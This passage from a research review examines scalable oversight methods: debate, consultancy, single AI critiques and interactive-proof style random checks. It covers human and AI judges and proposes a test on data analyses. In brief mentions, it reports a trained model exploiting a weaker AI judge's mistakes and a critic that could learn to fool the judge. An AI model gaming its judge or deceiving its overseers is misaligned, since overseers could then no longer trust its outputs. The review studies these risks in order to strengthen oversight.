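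The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold the false beliefs, it was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after.

GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the people both before and after the debates, although the study's title could suggest that people make better judges than AI models. GPT-5.2 had probably learned many of the facts in training, which also left it less room to improve. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

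### When the AI is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler kinds of help and found no overall benefit. Participants knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right. It was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with an AI model. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%. But on questions where the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments did better. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs to be repeated, but it suggests that an argument for the other side can help people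 notice an AI's mistakes.

In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also got a list of AI-written research questions to help them check the answer. That half averaged 73%, and the other half averaged 74%. Ten more people worked without any AI. They also averaged 73%, and the best two scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

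Both groups of freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits an existing belief. Someone who finds a source that supports one sentence of a report may start to trust the rest of it. The bias doesn't require a political stake like the one in the gun-control experiments, since few people have strong feelings about Lojban.

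### Why the baseline changes the conclusion

These studies and the COVID-19 study used different baselines, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Rahman and colleagues chose at random which answer the consultant would defend, so it was wrong about half the time. In the confirmation-bias studies, the AI gave its own answer. A person could score 75% just by agreeing with it, which is hard to beat.

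The COVID-19 data show how much this matters. Judges ended up with the correct answer in 183 of 218 sessions (84%) when the consultant defended it, but in only 86 of 230 (37%) when the consultant defended the wrong one. Suppose judges reacted in the same way to a consultant that was right more often:

| Consultant is right | Judges' accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy from always agreeing |
|---|---|---|
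| 50% of the time | 61% | 50% |
| 75% of the time | 72% | 75% |
| 90% of the time | 79% | 90% |

Judges were 70% accurate with debate, so consultancy would become more accurate than debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. An agent that analyzes company data normally argues for the conclusion it reached, so the lower rows of the table are closer to everyday use.

However, someone who always agrees catches no errors at all. With consultancy, the judges rejected 37% of the wrong claims and 16% of the right ones, a difference of 21 points. With debate, they chose correctly 70% of the time, which corresponds to catching 70% of wrong claims and rejecting 30% of right ones, a difference of 40 points. So debate made people much better at telling right from wrong, even though an accurate consultant could give them a higher score. (People who know that a consultant is usually right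 may also trust it more, and catch even fewer of its errors.)

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern frontier model that was free to choose its answer. Their own studies didn't include a full debate, so they don't show that debate would fail such a test.

### One criticism may be enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a consultant that was free to choose which side to argue, but the judges were AI models, not humans. The aim was to find out whether debate gives more accurate labels for training a model. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

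Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges did not reject many more of the right ones. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could test for both conditions before relying on an AI critic.

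The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. Leaving out the later exchanges changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairings. A company could therefore attach one independent AI criticism to each report and ask its raters to check it, which would be cheaper than a debate and quicker to read. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might also reveal confounders in experiments, but didn't test this.

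The later exchanges could still matter in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math problems with a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With debate, the judge stayed accurate and the model reached higher accuracy. They warn that unless developers restrict the critic, it can also learn to fool the judge.

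The two systems can also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had them look for the exact point on which they disagreed. AI judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. In the safety-course example, the point of disagreement would be whether trained drivers had fewer accidents than untrained drivers on the same shift.

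### When a person's checks give a guarantee

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can safely accept an AI's claim after checking only parts of it. They borrow from interactive proofs, a computer science method in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds.

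The main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organizer checks one at random against the original records. If the schedule breaks one requirement, the organizer has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. If the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly, a faulty schedule passes each check with a probability of at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. To limit the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%, the organizer needs 332 passed checks (0.991³³² is just under 0.05), which is more work than checking all 100 requirements twice.

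Random checks are much more useful when an error affects many records. Suppose a rater wants to rule out that an agent miscoded 10% or more of a company's customers. If it had, the probability of passing each check would be at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91, so checking 32 random customers is enough.

The method rejects a claim after one failed check, so a rater's mistakes can cause false alarms. In the worst case, where every mistake makes a correct record look wrong, a rater who errs on 10% of checks would accept a perfect dataset only 3% of the time after 32 checks (0.9³²). A longer review is more likely to catch a false claim but also more likely to reject a sound one. Zhang and colleagues show that sometimes no length of review meets the targets for both kinds of error, and that easier checks or better tools may then help more than extra rounds.

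The guarantee also requires a way to sample from everything that could make the claim false. Random checks from a company's customer list could support the accident counts for the drivers, but random checks could not support the claim that the course prevented accidents, because nobody has a complete list of possible confounders.

The researchers tested a looser version of the dialogue using only AI models. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of another model's deliberately wrong answers, or 9% when that model also knew it was facing a smaller one. On a harder set of questions, with a prover that was trying to answer correctly, it accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones. Questioning an AI doesn't protect against wrong answers if the questioner can't evaluate the replies.

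### Testing debate on data analyses

None of these experiments had people judge an AI's analysis of a dataset. The closest in subject is *CRAwDAD* (2025), in which two models debate formal questions about cause and effect without a judge.

A good test would use analyses that agents wrote from simulated company data. Half of the analyses should be sound, and the false claims in the rest should be plausible. Some flaws should be visible in the report, and others only in the data or the log. The agent that wrote an analysis should defend the conclusion it reached.

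The researchers would then randomly assign raters to get the report alone, a chance to question the agent, one AI criticism, or a full debate. Every group should have the same total time. Within each group, half of the raters should be able to check the debaters' statements against the data, which would show how far debate depends on objections the judge can verify. The opponent should also have to attack the sound analyses, because a critic that can make good work look bad could lead raters to reject it.

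Such a test would need about 350 independent judgments of flawed analyses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, plus a similar number of judgments of sound analyses to measure false alarms. The 507 participants in the study with Claude Opus 4.5 were split across five experiments and made one judgment each, so each experiment could reliably detect only much larger effects.
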